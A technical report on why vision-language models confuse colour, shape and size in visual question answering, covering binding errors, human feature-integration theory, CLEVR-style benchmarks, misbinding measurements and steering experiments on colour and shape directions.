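# Attribute cross-talk in multimodal models: why colour and shape get confused in visual question answering

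## How a model answers a question about a picture, and what binding means

A vision-language model, or VLM, is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. One common use is visual question answering, in which a person supplies a picture and asks a question about it. Given a picture of a red square and a blue circle, a VLM will sometimes report a blue square. The picture does contain a square and something blue, but the model has paired the colour with the wrong shape.

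Colour, shape and size are attributes of an object (psychologists usually say "features"), and binding means representing which attributes belong to the same object. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as the ability to tell which features belong to which objects in a scene with several objects. A model makes a binding error, or misbinding, when it gives an object an attribute that belongs to a different object in the picture. The blue square is also an illusory conjunction, which is a reported object whose attributes are all in the picture but never together in one object.

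"Cross-talk" has no fixed technical meaning. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms "binding errors" and "interference" for mistakes like this one. This report uses "attribute cross-talk" for any error in which one attribute affects the reading of another, whether they belong to the same object or to different objects. The term covers misbinding and cases where an object's colour distorts the reading of its own shape.

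### From pixels to an answer

Most current open-weight VLMs consist of an image encoder, a projection and a language model. The encoder first cuts the image into square patches. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 models divide an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. The encoder flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and uses a learned linear projection to convert the list into a vector, a row of numbers of fixed length. At this point the vector for a patch inside the red square contains no information about the rest of the picture.

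Self-attention changes that in the following layers. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each input vector. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. Position *i* receives the sum over *j* of *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, where the weight *a*ᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) and *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The vector for a patch on the edge of the square can therefore include information from the rest of the square and from the circle. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of such models, describes the resulting vectors, called spatial tokens, as capturing both local details and global structure. Each token still corresponds to a place in the image, but according to *ConvCue* (2026) it may also carry context from elsewhere, so the token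 over the square may not describe only the square.

The language model cannot use these vectors directly, because it has its own vector space. The projection, which may be a single matrix or a small network, maps the spatial tokens into that space, and many models reduce the number of tokens around the same step. Gemma 3 averages the vectors in blocks of four by four patches before projecting them, which leaves 256 tokens, each covering 56 by 56 pixels. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models merge blocks of two by two with a two-layer network. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) also describes a second route for visual information. The model takes features from three different levels of the encoder, projects each set separately, and adds them to the internal vectors of the language model's first three layers. In either design, if two small objects fall within one block, a single token has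 to carry the attributes of both.

The projected image tokens then join the question tokens in one sequence, which the language model processes through further layers of self-attention before predicting the answer one token at a time. In LLaVA-More, the model examined in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), the image tokens come first and a mask stops every position from attending to later ones, so the question cannot alter the vectors at the image positions. The question and answer positions must instead retrieve what they need from the image positions. For "What colour is the square?", they must retrieve red from the tokens that describe the square, and not the circle's blue. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, accordingly place the comparison between question and picture inside the language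 model. A wrong colour in the answer does not by itself show whether the encoder never recorded the pairing or the language model had the pairing available but retrieved the colour of the wrong object.

### Embedding models

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is an embedding model and does not write answers. It turns a whole image into one vector and a whole caption into another, then scores how well they match by their cosine similarity, *u*·*v*/(‖*u*‖‖*v*‖), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

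Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. For each batch of *N* pairs, training raises the similarity of the *N* true pairs and lowers that of the *N*² − *N* false ones. Their batches of 32,768 pairs each contained more than a billion false pairings. They had first tried to train a model to predict each caption's words, but found this hard to scale. Matching whole captions to images was easier, and learning became four times as efficient when they replaced word prediction with matching in a simple baseline that ignored word order.

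CLIP's compression of each image and each caption into a single vector matters for binding. "A red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle" contain the same words, so CLIP can prefer the right caption only if the image vector and the caption vector encode, in matching ways, which colour goes with which shape. In transformer-based versions of CLIP, the image vector comes from a summary token (the "CLS" token), an extra position that gathers information from all the patches. A VLM normally passes on the spatial tokens instead, so it avoids this particular compression.

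Developers commonly take a VLM's image encoder from an embedding model. LLaVA-More uses CLIP's encoder, while Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL use versions of SigLIP, a similar model from Google. Findings about CLIP's encoder are therefore relevant to VLMs, though a failure of CLIP's final matching score may not carry over.

### Directions, probes and steering

To find where a pairing gets lost, researchers have to look at the model's vectors. Much of this work assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the vector space, so that a vector represents "red" more strongly the further it extends along the red direction. Savietto and colleagues compute the red direction by averaging the token vectors for red shapes in many positions, subtracting the overall average, and rescaling the result to length one.

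A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to test what information the vectors contain. For example, they might record the vectors for thousands of pictures, label each picture by whether it contains a red square, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the classifier can extract the information from the vectors, but not that the model uses it when it answers. Savietto and colleagues also warn that a probe may rely on shortcuts that separate the examples in its training set but miss the more general structure.

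A failed probe also doesn't show that the information is missing from the model's vectors. Huang and colleagues use a probe's loss (its penalty for wrong or unsure predictions) to estimate how much uncertainty about the objects in a scene remains, given those vectors. They prove that the expected loss can never be lower than the true remaining uncertainty. But it can easily be higher if the probe is too simple or its training too short, which makes the vectors seem to contain less information than they do.

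Steering goes beyond reading. Researchers change the vectors along a chosen direction and check whether the answer changes with them. If *r* and *b* are the directions for red and blue, each of length one, Savietto and colleagues replace every image token *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*r*)*r* + (*h*·*r*)*b*

which removes however much red the token holds and puts the same amount of blue in its place. They took their colour directions from synthetic pictures of coloured shapes and then tried them on photographs. With this change Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model in the Qwen series, described a red rose as blue, in fluent text that stayed on topic. On a set of 60 photographs, ten for each of six colours, they compared directions from averaging with directions from probes, and the averaged ones consistently steered better. That is a concrete case of the gap between reading and using: the direction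 that serves a classifier well is not necessarily the one that the language model relies on.

The rose experiment shows that the model relies on these directions when it names a colour, but not how it binds that colour to one object rather than its neighbour. The intervention altered all the image tokens at once, and the picture had only one flower to describe.

### The binding problem in human vision

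The word "binding", and many of the tests that researchers give to VLMs, come from the psychology of human vision. Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* that people register simple features, such as colour and orientation, early, automatically and across the whole visual field at once. Joining the features into objects comes later and requires attention, which moves from one location to the next. They called attention the "glue" that holds an object's features together.

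In their first experiment, six people searched cards that held 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. In one condition the target was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, so neither colour nor shape alone identified it. Psychologists call this a conjunctive search. In the other condition the target was any blue letter or any S. Search time for the green T rose linearly with the number of letters, at a scanning rate of about 60 milliseconds per letter. When the card contained a blue letter or an S, each additional letter added only about 3 milliseconds. On cards with a green T, search time rose 0.43 times as steeply as on cards without one, which is close to the half expected if people check the letters one at a time and stop when they reach the target.

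If attention binds features together, people should sometimes combine them wrongly when their attention is elsewhere. In *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, Treisman and Schmidt (1982) give the example of a vase of flowers. People see a red rose, green leaves and a grey vase, and are seldom aware of seeing a green rose or a red vase. Treisman and Schmidt proposed that such mistakes may occur when a display is very brief, when it overloads the viewer, or when a competing task takes up attention. According to *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres*, observers who see blue As and red Bs for an instant quite often report a blue B or a red A, and do so more often than they report a colour or letter that was not on the display. This difference matters because poor visibility alone would also produce many reports of absent features, such as a green A. Damage to the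 parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the brain, can also lead to wrong combinations, according to *The structure of illusory conjunctions reveals hierarchical binding of multipart objects*.

Attention in this theory differs from the self-attention inside a VLM. Treisman and Gelade meant a process that selects one location at a time, while self-attention computes weighted sums at all image positions in parallel. Savietto and colleagues think the lack of this serial step is one reason VLMs blend objects.

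### Doubts about the classical account

Vision scientists now dispute parts of this account, beginning with the role of attention. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions: Does inattention really matter?*, objected that the original test of inattention had also changed other things, including how long the display lasted and how soon people gave their report. Several studies before VanRullen, Reddy and Fei-Fei's *Binding is a local problem for natural objects and scenes* (2005) had suggested that people can tell apart isolated natural scenes, objects or faces with almost no attention. At *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century*, a 2026 Vision Sciences Society symposium, Peter Tse and colleagues reported that training reduces how much each additional item slows a conjunctive search, until the target seems to pop out, and that the improvement transfers to combinations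 people had not practised.

The other dispute is over whether different parts of the brain handle colour and shape. The binding problem looks most pressing if they do. Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, argue that the brain has no such division and that the binding problem may be an artefact of assuming one. Their main new evidence is a study that tested more than 300 stroke patients on eight visual abilities, including colour and shape. It found no consistent link between the loss of any one ability and damage to a particular region. The study did reproduce the known link between damage to early visual areas and blind regions in the visual field, so the method could find an effect.

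Overlap between colour and shape does not by itself solve the problem, because a brain region can hold information about both without recording which colour belongs with which shape. Taylor and Xu (2022), in *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction*, scanned people who were looking at red and green spirals. Some blocks alternated red clockwise spirals with green anticlockwise ones, and others used the opposite pairing, so the two kinds of block differed only in how colour and orientation were combined. Several early visual areas carried information about the pairing. When they used curvy and spiky patterns instead of spirals, they found no such signal, even though most of the regions they examined held information about both colour and form.

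Campbell and colleagues found binding errors in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and other leading VLMs of 2024, most of all in scenes where many objects shared a colour or a shape. Scholte and de Haan therefore go too far, at least for VLMs, when they extend their argument to artificial networks and say that these "do not suffer from the binding problem" because they never separate the features in the first place. Campbell and colleagues argue that the problem arises whenever one shared set of resources has to represent several things at once, regardless of where anything is located in a brain. This applies to a VLM that uses the same "red" for squares and circles.

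The disagreement among vision scientists has since narrowed. Roelfsema and Serre (2026) replied to the original article in *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision*, and Scholte and de Haan (2026) answered them in a letter also titled *Beyond binding*. Scholte and de Haan still hold that the brain has specialised areas but no separate store for each feature, and that most natural objects need no special binding step because their colours, textures and outlines occur together predictably. But they agree with their critics that attention and related processes become necessary when those regularities don't help. Coloured squares and circles are such a case, since a square's shape doesn't make it likely to be red.

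## Questions that combine colour, shape and size, and the errors behind a wrong answer

Suppose a picture contains a large red cube, a small blue cube and a small red sphere, and someone asks a VLM, "What colour is the small cube?" The answer is blue. The model needs both "small" and "cube" to identify the right object, because the picture has two small objects and two cubes. The other two objects are both red, so a model that fails to use either size or shape may answer "red". Other errors can also lead to "red", and the answer alone doesn't show which one occurred.

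### CLEVR and its question programs

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, turned questions of this kind into a controlled test. Their 100,000 images are computer renderings of three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, in one of two sizes and eight colours, with a surface of shiny metal or matte rubber. Because software generated the scenes, the dataset includes an exact list of every object's attributes and position. Software also generated almost a million questions, each with a program that computes the answer from that list. For the small cube, the program is:

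`query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, filter_size(small, scene()))))`

The program runs from the inside outwards. The "scene" function returns all three objects. The size filter keeps the small blue cube and the small red sphere, and the shape filter then keeps only the cube. The "unique" function checks that exactly one object remains, and "query_color" returns blue. The two filters would give the same result in either order. A VLM doesn't run a program like this, but to answer reliably it has to do the equivalent of selecting by size and shape and reading the colour.

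The "unique" check matters because, if the picture had two small cubes of different colours, the question would have no single answer and a benchmark could count a reasonable reply as an error. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) reports faults in 138 of 600 questions built from CLEVR scenes. These included 23 of the 150 questions about attributes, which were faulty because their descriptions fitted more than one object.

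Some questions are easier than they look. Johnson and colleagues removed steps from each question's program for as long as it still gave the same answer, and called the shortest version the "effective question". For example, if the question is "What colour is the small cube?" and the picture contains a small blue cube, a large red cube and a small red sphere, the program needs both the size and shape filters. If the large cube were blue too, the size filter would be unnecessary, and a model that ignored size would still get the answer right. All the models they tested made more errors as the effective question grew longer, while the length of the full question made no clear difference.

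Those models were small networks trained on CLEVR itself. The best network was right 93% of the time when a question asked for an attribute of an object identified by its position relative to another. It was right 78% of the time when the object was identified by a shared attribute, such as "the same size as the cube". Every network scored about 50%, no better than guessing, on questions about whether two objects had the same colour, size or material.

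Current VLMs can handle a far wider range of questions. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested 33 models on 12,855 questions from 19 benchmarks. Across 11 kinds of visual task, including attribute recognition, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra had an average accuracy of 87%, compared with 72% for the open models.

Averages like these can hide much weaker results on generated tests in the style of CLEVR. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) introduces one such test, BedBench, whose objects consist of 10 to 15 coloured blocks shown from two opposite sides. One task is to count the blocks of every colour, which in CLEVR's terms is a colour filter followed by a count, repeated for 12 colours. People got the whole list right 93.3% of the time. The best of 16 models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 7.2% of the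 time. Much of the difficulty came from the 3D objects. When the same blocks appeared as separate flat tiles, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 3.0% to 52.4%, and then to 89.8% once gold and yellow counted as the same colour. A large part of the apparent miscounting on the flat tiles therefore came from colour naming.

### Five errors that produce the same answer

At least five errors could lead a model to call the small blue cube red. Researchers can test for each one by changing the picture or the question.

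| Error | How it leads to "red" | Test | Result that points to this error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbinding | The model gives the small cube the colour of the sphere or the large cube. | Recolour a neighbour, for example by painting the sphere green. | The answer changes to "green". |
| Attribute leakage | The cube's own shape or size distorts the reading of its colour. | Remove the other objects, then change the shape of the one that remains. | A blue cube on its own still comes out "red", but a blue sphere comes out "blue". |
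| Answer from expectation | The model gives the colour that such an object usually has. | Use a familiar object in an untypical colour, such as a blue strawberry. | The model calls the strawberry red but names the colour of a plain blue shape correctly. |
| Failure to see the attribute | The cube covers too little of the image for the model to register its colour, so it guesses. | Enlarge the cube without changing anything else. | The error disappears. |
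| Correct facts wrongly combined | The model can report every object's size, shape and colour but picks the wrong object. | Ask for each fact separately, then ask the full question. | The separate answers are right and the full answer is wrong. |

These tests don't separate the errors perfectly, because leakage and expectation overlap. A model trained mostly on red cubes might call a lone blue cube red, and that mistake would fit either category. Johnson and colleagues' experiment, in which cubes and cylinders swapped colours between training and testing, has the same ambiguity.

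Researchers often remove the other objects by cropping the picture, which usually also enlarges the target. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) separates the benefit of removing the background from that of enlargement, and finds that models differ in which matters more. An error that disappears in a crop could therefore have been misbinding or a failure to see the target. Failures to see are probably uncommon in the strongest models when the object is reasonably large. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, scored 94% in Kim and Moon's tests on finding details in high-resolution images.

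Misbinding is hardest to tell apart from an error in which the model reads the facts correctly but combines them wrongly. Suppose the question is about the cube's colour, but the model picks the sphere by mistake and reads its colour correctly. Painting the sphere green would change the answer to "green". It would also do so if the model had picked the cube but given it the sphere's colour. Asking for each fact separately helps, but a model may process the picture differently when it answers a simpler question.

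### Tracing a wrong colour to another object

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *InstaBind-Lite*, carried out the most direct measurement of misbinding in photographs. They selected 524 images containing 529 groups of three to six objects of the same kind, such as cars, cups or people, for a total of 1,773 objects. For each object they recorded its colour (for people, the colour of their upper clothing), its place in the row, its neighbours and a box around it. They left out tiny or badly hidden objects and those with uncertain colours. The benchmark has 9,580 questions at four levels:

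- Level 1 gives a position and asks for a colour, as in "What color is the leftmost car?" (1,773 questions).
- Level 2 gives a colour and asks for a position, as in "Where is the red car?" (1,773).
- Level 3 identifies the object through its neighbour, as in "What color is the car to the right of the red car?" (2,488).
- Level 4 asks the model to confirm or reject a statement, as in "Is the middle car red?" (3,546).

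The annotations show whether a wrong answer matches another object in the group. If the leftmost car is blue, the next one red and the third white, a model that answers "red" when asked for the leftmost car's colour has made an error of misbinding from a neighbour. The answer "green" matches nothing in the group, and Xu and colleagues class it as an out-of-set error. Ordinary accuracy marks both answers as wrong without distinguishing them. A test for invented objects or colours would miss the "red" error, because the picture does contain a red car.

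They tested five open models and two commercial ones, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus. Except in the fourth column, the table shows misbinding as a percentage of all questions at the levels shown. The paper gives rates for all questions and for levels 1 and 3 together, and the last column is calculated from these by subtraction.

| Model | Accuracy, all levels | Misbinding, all levels | Misbinding as a share of wrong answers | Misbinding, levels 1 and 3 | Misbinding, levels 2 and 4 |
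|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 50.4% | 8.9% | 9.6% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 29.2% | 7.2% | 4.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7% | 14.0% | 60.1% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% | 56.6% | 14.6% | 12.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3% | 18.6% | 67.1% | 20.6% | 17.0% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2% | 19.0% | 65.8% | 21.8% | 16.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 74.5% | 34.3% | 33.8% |

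Misbinding averaged 19.8% in the open models and 7.6% in the commercial ones. It was more common than out-of-set errors in every model except Gemini, where the figures were 5.8% and 9.7% respectively. All seven models were less accurate on levels 1 and 3, which ask for a colour, than on levels 2 and 4. Gemini, for instance, got 71.5% right on the colour levels and about 87% on the other two. Part of that gap must come from level 4, where a yes-or-no guess has an even chance of being right.

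About 81% of the misbindings matched the object next to the target, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence of competition between neighbours. But chance alone would produce a high figure, because most of the groups are small. In a group of three, a model that picked one of the other two objects at random would choose a neighbour two times in three. Over all the groups, random picks on level 1 questions would match a neighbour about 60% of the time. The excess over that figure could also come from miscounting. A model that mistakes the third car for the second and reads its colour correctly gives a neighbour's colour without binding anything wrongly. On level 3 questions, a model that simply repeats "red" when asked about the car to the right of the red car is also counted as copying from a neighbour.

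The cropping test also suggests that some answers counted as misbinding may have another cause. For the 4,261 questions at levels 1 and 3, Xu and colleagues cut out the target object with a narrow margin and asked for its colour. Misbinding fell from 34.3% to 15.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 21.8% to 11.2% for MiniCPM-V, so the surrounding objects (or the small size of the target) clearly mattered for these models. But it fell only from 14.6% to 12.7% for Qwen2.5-VL, and rose from 7.2% to 9.0% for Gemini. A model can't copy a colour from an object that has been cropped out, and although some crops still contained a piece of a neighbour, that seems unlikely to explain so many cases. More probably, the models often misread the target's colour or gave it a different name, and the answer happened to match another object in the group, as when a model calls a silver car grey and a grey car stands beside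 it.

The accuracy scores fit this explanation. Gemini was right about only 71.5% of the cropped objects, which is low for naming the colour of one object in plain view. In *Beyond Correct Answers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models chose between a true and a false statement about an object's colour, and nine of ten were right 94% to 98% of the time. Choosing between two statements is easier than naming a colour, but it also removes disagreements over whether a car is silver or grey. Xu and colleagues checked by hand 200 answers their software had sorted and agreed with it every time, which shows that the software sorted the answers correctly but not that every colour label was beyond dispute. The rates in the table are therefore best read as upper limits on misbinding. The ranking of the models is more secure, since all seven were scored against the same labels.

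Xu and colleagues also asked the open models to list every object in the group with its colour before answering. This lowered InternVL3's misbinding from 14.0% to 9.7%, so some of its errors came from failing to use colours that it could report correctly. The longer instructions reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 22.6 percentage points.

### Answers from expectation

A plain cube has no usual colour, so a test for expectation needs familiar objects. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, collected 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge. In 282 of them an object has the wrong colour, and 773 reverse the usual order of sizes. The rest concern counts, weights, and places or times. The researchers asked six open models of up to 9 billion parameters each question twice, once telling them to consider only the image and once telling them to ignore it. For a watermelon with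 a red rind, the right answer is "red" under the first instruction and "green" under the second.

A model gets credit for a picture only if it assigns the higher probability to the right answer both times. A model that chose at random would get credit for 25% of the pictures. One that always followed the image, or always followed its expectations, would get credit for none.

The six models averaged 14.7%, so they often stuck to one source whatever the instruction. They tended to rely on what they expected for counts, weights, and places or times, and on the image for colour and size. One model still called the watermelon's rind red after being told to ignore the picture. Their average on colour was 32.8%, the highest of the five categories. Expectation is therefore not the most likely reason for a wrong colour in models like these, even when the object has a strong usual colour, and it is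 even less likely for a cube, which has no usual colour.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the untypical colours were still present in the last layer of three models. They took the vectors at the image positions in that layer and trained a separate network to redraw the picture from them. They trained it only on ordinary photographs, so that it would not learn to produce untypical colours by itself. People then answered the original questions using the redrawn pictures. In a sample of 50 pictures per attribute, their answers matched the untypical colour in 94% to 98% of cases and the reversed size in 92% to 98%. The models had kept this information through to the last layer, so when they failed to report it, the cause lay in how they used it.

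Training on 1,136 of the pictures about places and times supports this view. It raised the average from 14.7% to 52.7%, with large gains on colour, even though the training set had no colour questions. In all these tests, the models had to answer without first working through the problem in text, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

A model can also answer correctly from expectation, which makes it look better at reading colours than it is. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, built three-option colour questions about photographs. One wrong option is the colour of another object in the photograph, and the other is an unrelated colour. When Chodavarapu replaced every photograph with a plain grey image, Idefics2-8B's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 54.3%, still well above the 33.3% expected from guessing.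 LLaVA-1.5-7B's fell from 56.2% to 34.3%, so almost all of its accuracy above chance had depended on the photographs.

### Right facts, wrong combination

Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, used pictures of cards to study the last of the five errors. Each card shows an item's cost, weight, value, colour and type, and lists the items it is compatible with. In the hardest version, the model sees eight cards and has to choose three. The three must stay within limits on cost and weight, include a required colour, respect a limit on types, and be compatible with one another. Exactly one of the 56 possible sets meets every condition.

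Qwen2.5-VL-3B read every fact correctly on all 8,000 cards when shown them one at a time, but it found the valid set in only 5.75% of the eight-card pictures. The full grid might have made the cards harder to read, so Dai and colleagues also asked for each fact with the whole grid in view. The model got every fact right in 362 of the 400 pictures, but found the valid set in only 5.8% of those. Larger models did better, but were still much worse at finding the set than at reading the cards. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly and found the valid set in 19.75% of the pictures. Its score rose to only 33.5% when it received the same facts as text, so most of its failures had little to do with vision.

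The question about the small cube demands much less than the full task. In the most similar test, the model is given the attributes of the target cards and only has to return those cards. Qwen2.5-VL-7B returned exactly the right cards 97.5% of the time, against 12.25% for the full task, and the weakest of four models did so 65.75% of the time. Another test kept only some of the conditions. The four models succeeded in 90% to 96% of cases with just the rules about colour and type, 37% to 56% with just the limits on cost and weight, and 12% to 48% with just the compatibility rule. Fewer conditions allow more valid sets, which explains part of the improvement. Even so, the main difficulties seem to be adding up numbers and checking items against one another, and finding a small cube requires neither.

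Dai and colleagues also looked for the point in Qwen2.5-VL-3B at which a wrong choice of set becomes fixed. In four-card pictures, they changed one card outside the correct set to make it look attractive, and kept 99 cases in which the model then answered wrongly. They then replaced the internal vectors at one layer with those from the unchanged picture. This corrected 88% of the wrong answers when done about two-thirds of the way through the model, but only 3% at about three-quarters of the way, so the answer was evidently already fixed by then.

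In BedBench, researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to count coloured blocks, and it then got the full list of counts right for 68.6% of objects. They also asked it which colours were the most common, which can be worked out from a correct list. It was right 35.0% of the time from the images and 74.2% when it received its own counts as text. For objects whose counts it had got entirely right, the figures were 40.8% and 99.4%. The model could produce the list and draw the conclusion from it, but it usually didn't do both when it had only the images. This limits what the test for combination errors can show, because a model that answers a separate question correctly may not work out the same fact while answering the full one.

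### Size

Whether a cube is small usually depends on the other cubes or objects in view, while its colour and shape don't. The space it takes up in a photograph also depends on its distance from the camera. CLEVR avoids the need for comparison by giving each object one of two fixed sizes, so a cube on its own can still be small. In everyday pictures, "small" does involve a comparison, which makes the tests for colour and shape harder to apply to size. Removing a large cube can make it unclear what "small" means, so a neighbour that changes the answer to a question about size hasn't necessarily caused an error.

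Researchers don't always distinguish the two meanings of "size". *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) extends CLEVR with questions about the absolute size of one object and questions that compare several objects, but puts both under the heading "size".

Ma and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of size with colour. They used 96 photographs for each attribute, each showing two objects that differed in it. For a photograph of a small cup beside a large bowl, a model would have to choose the true statement "the cup is small" over one that named the wrong object ("the bowl is small") or the wrong size ("the cup is large"). Nine of the ten models chose correctly 76% to 85% of the time for size, compared with 94% to 98% for colour. The tenth, Gemma 4, scored below 50% on both, probably because of a problem with how it gave its answers. The gap appears in all nine of the other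 models, but 96 photographs is a small sample, and people disagree more about what is large than about what is red.

Some of these errors may come from the link between size and distance. Nearby objects usually look larger, and *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) tests whether models rely on this when they judge which of two objects is farther away. Models that did so lost accuracy as the farther object grew larger than the nearer one. In Molmo-7B, extra training raised overall accuracy but also widened the accuracy gap between pictures that fitted the usual pattern and those that didn't. The study shows that size distorts judgements of distance, but it doesn't test whether a model would call a large cube small because it is far away.

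Models also struggle with size when distance is not a factor. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) tests whether models notice that an object has changed size between two images. Their accuracy depended more on the object's size than on the proportional change, and they were reliable only for big changes to large objects. *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the embedding models CLIP and SigLIP matched pictures to size words only modestly better than chance.

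This evidence is limited, and none of these studies of size tests whether a model can name the colour of an object distinguished only by its size. InstaBind-Lite doesn't test this either, since it identifies objects by position or colour. A version of the three-object picture could. If the large cube were changed to green and the sphere stayed red, the answer "green" would suggest that the model had failed to select by size, while "red" would suggest that it had failed to select by shape.

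## Whether colour leaks into shape within a single object

Unlike misbinding, which needs at least two objects, attribute leakage can occur with only one. For example, a model would show leakage if it misidentified the shape of a lone cube because the cube was blue. Taken literally, leakage means that the model's representation of colour interferes with its representation of shape, and researchers can look for this in the model's vectors as well as in its answers.

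### What leakage predicts

Suppose the language model judges how square an object is by how far the object's token *h* extends along a "square" direction *s*. The steering formula of Savietto and colleagues replaces whatever red a token holds with the same amount of blue. It changes the square reading by

(*h*·*r*)(*b*·*s* − *r*·*s*)

where *r* and *b* are the directions for red and blue. If both colours are at right angles to *s*, the reading stays the same. It also stays the same if red and blue overlap with square equally, so leakage requires colours to differ in their overlap with a shape. For example, if the token holds 10 units of red, *r*·*s* is 0.1 and *b*·*s* is −0.1, the square reading falls by 2 units. Whether the model then stops calling the object a square depends on how large the reading was to begin with.

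If colour leaks into shape, some colour directions should overlap with some shape directions, and steering an object's colour should sometimes change the shape the model reports. Both predictions assume that the model has a general direction for "square". A compositional code has one, because it uses the same vector for "square" whatever the colour. A conjunctive code has a separate vector for each combination, such as "red square", so the model would have to learn each coloured square separately.

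### Colour and shape directions in three models

Savietto and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They worked with the image tokens at the input to the language model. Their drawings showed flat squares, triangles, circles, pentagons, stars and hearts in six colours on a white background.

They extracted directions in several ways. The averaging method used drawings that each contained one shape, with each of the 36 colour-shape combinations shown in 81 positions. The probe method used drawings with many shapes. Each probe consists mainly of one learned vector *u*, which is used both to give more weight to tokens that resemble it and to score the weighted sum of the tokens to determine whether, say, red is present. After training, *u* serves as the red direction. A third method keeps only the main axes along which the probe vectors vary. For the 36 combinations,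 it keeps ten axes, because in a purely additive code six colours vary along five axes and six shapes along another five.

The table shows how often steering produced the intended answer.

| What they steered | Method | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, in photographs | Averaging | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Colour, in photographs | Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Colour, in photographs | Probe, main axes only | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
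| Colour and shape together, in drawings | Averaging | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Colour and shape together, in drawings | Probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Colour and shape together, in drawings | Probe, main axes only | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Shape, in photographs | Averaging | 19.7% | 1.1% | 25.8% |
| Shape, in photographs | Probe | 0.3% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Shape, in photographs | Probe, main axes only | 9.3% | 22.0% | 0.9% |

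The colour probes recognised colours in new drawings with at least 99.6% accuracy but failed to steer Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. The averaged colour directions worked on photographs of many kinds of objects, even though they came from drawings with a single shade of each colour. Savietto and colleagues take this as a sign that the models code colour independently of shape.

The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers asked only about colour after changing it. A direction that turns roses, cars and cups blue could also distort their shapes slightly. Qwen2.5-VL still called the blue rose a rose, but this is a limited test of shape because it covers only one flower, which the model could have recognised by its distinctive texture.

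The experiment with drawings has a similar gap. The researchers steered one object into another, such as a red square into a blue triangle, in scenes of 4 to 40 objects. They counted the steering as successful only if the model reported the blue triangle, no longer reported the red square and still reported a third object correctly. The old and new objects always differed in both colour and shape, so the test can't show whether changing the colour alone would have disturbed the shape.

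The better evidence comes from comparing the 36 vectors with one another. If the code is additive, the vector for a red square is roughly *r* + *s* and the vector for a blue circle is roughly *b* + *c*. Their dot product is

*r*·*b* + *s*·*c* + *r*·*c* + *b*·*s*

The last two terms each pair a colour with a shape. If leakage made these terms large, the similarity of two objects would depend on which colours and shapes they had. Savietto and colleagues found that it depended on whether the objects shared a colour or a shape, not on which colour or shape it was. In Gemma 3, the similarities fell into three separate groups, for pairs with the same colour, the same shape and neither in common. The other two models showed the same pattern with every method, although the main-axes method produces part of this pattern itself by discarding whatever doesn't fit an additive code.

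A large overlap between colour and shape is unlikely for simple drawings, because it would have blurred those groups. Each group still has some spread, so small overlaps are possible.

The results for shape in photographs limit how far this finding generalises. Savietto and colleagues took 297 questions of the form "What shape is …?" from an existing dataset and steered only the examples that a model had answered correctly. The success rate was low and depended heavily on the starting shape. With averaged directions, Qwen2.5-VL changed its answer as intended in 86% of attempts that began with a star and 1% of those that began with a square. The researchers suggest that being a square differs from being a square-shaped object, such as a road sign or a pool, and that drawings capture only the former. If so, the shape directions found to be separate from colour are not quite the ones the models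 use for real objects.

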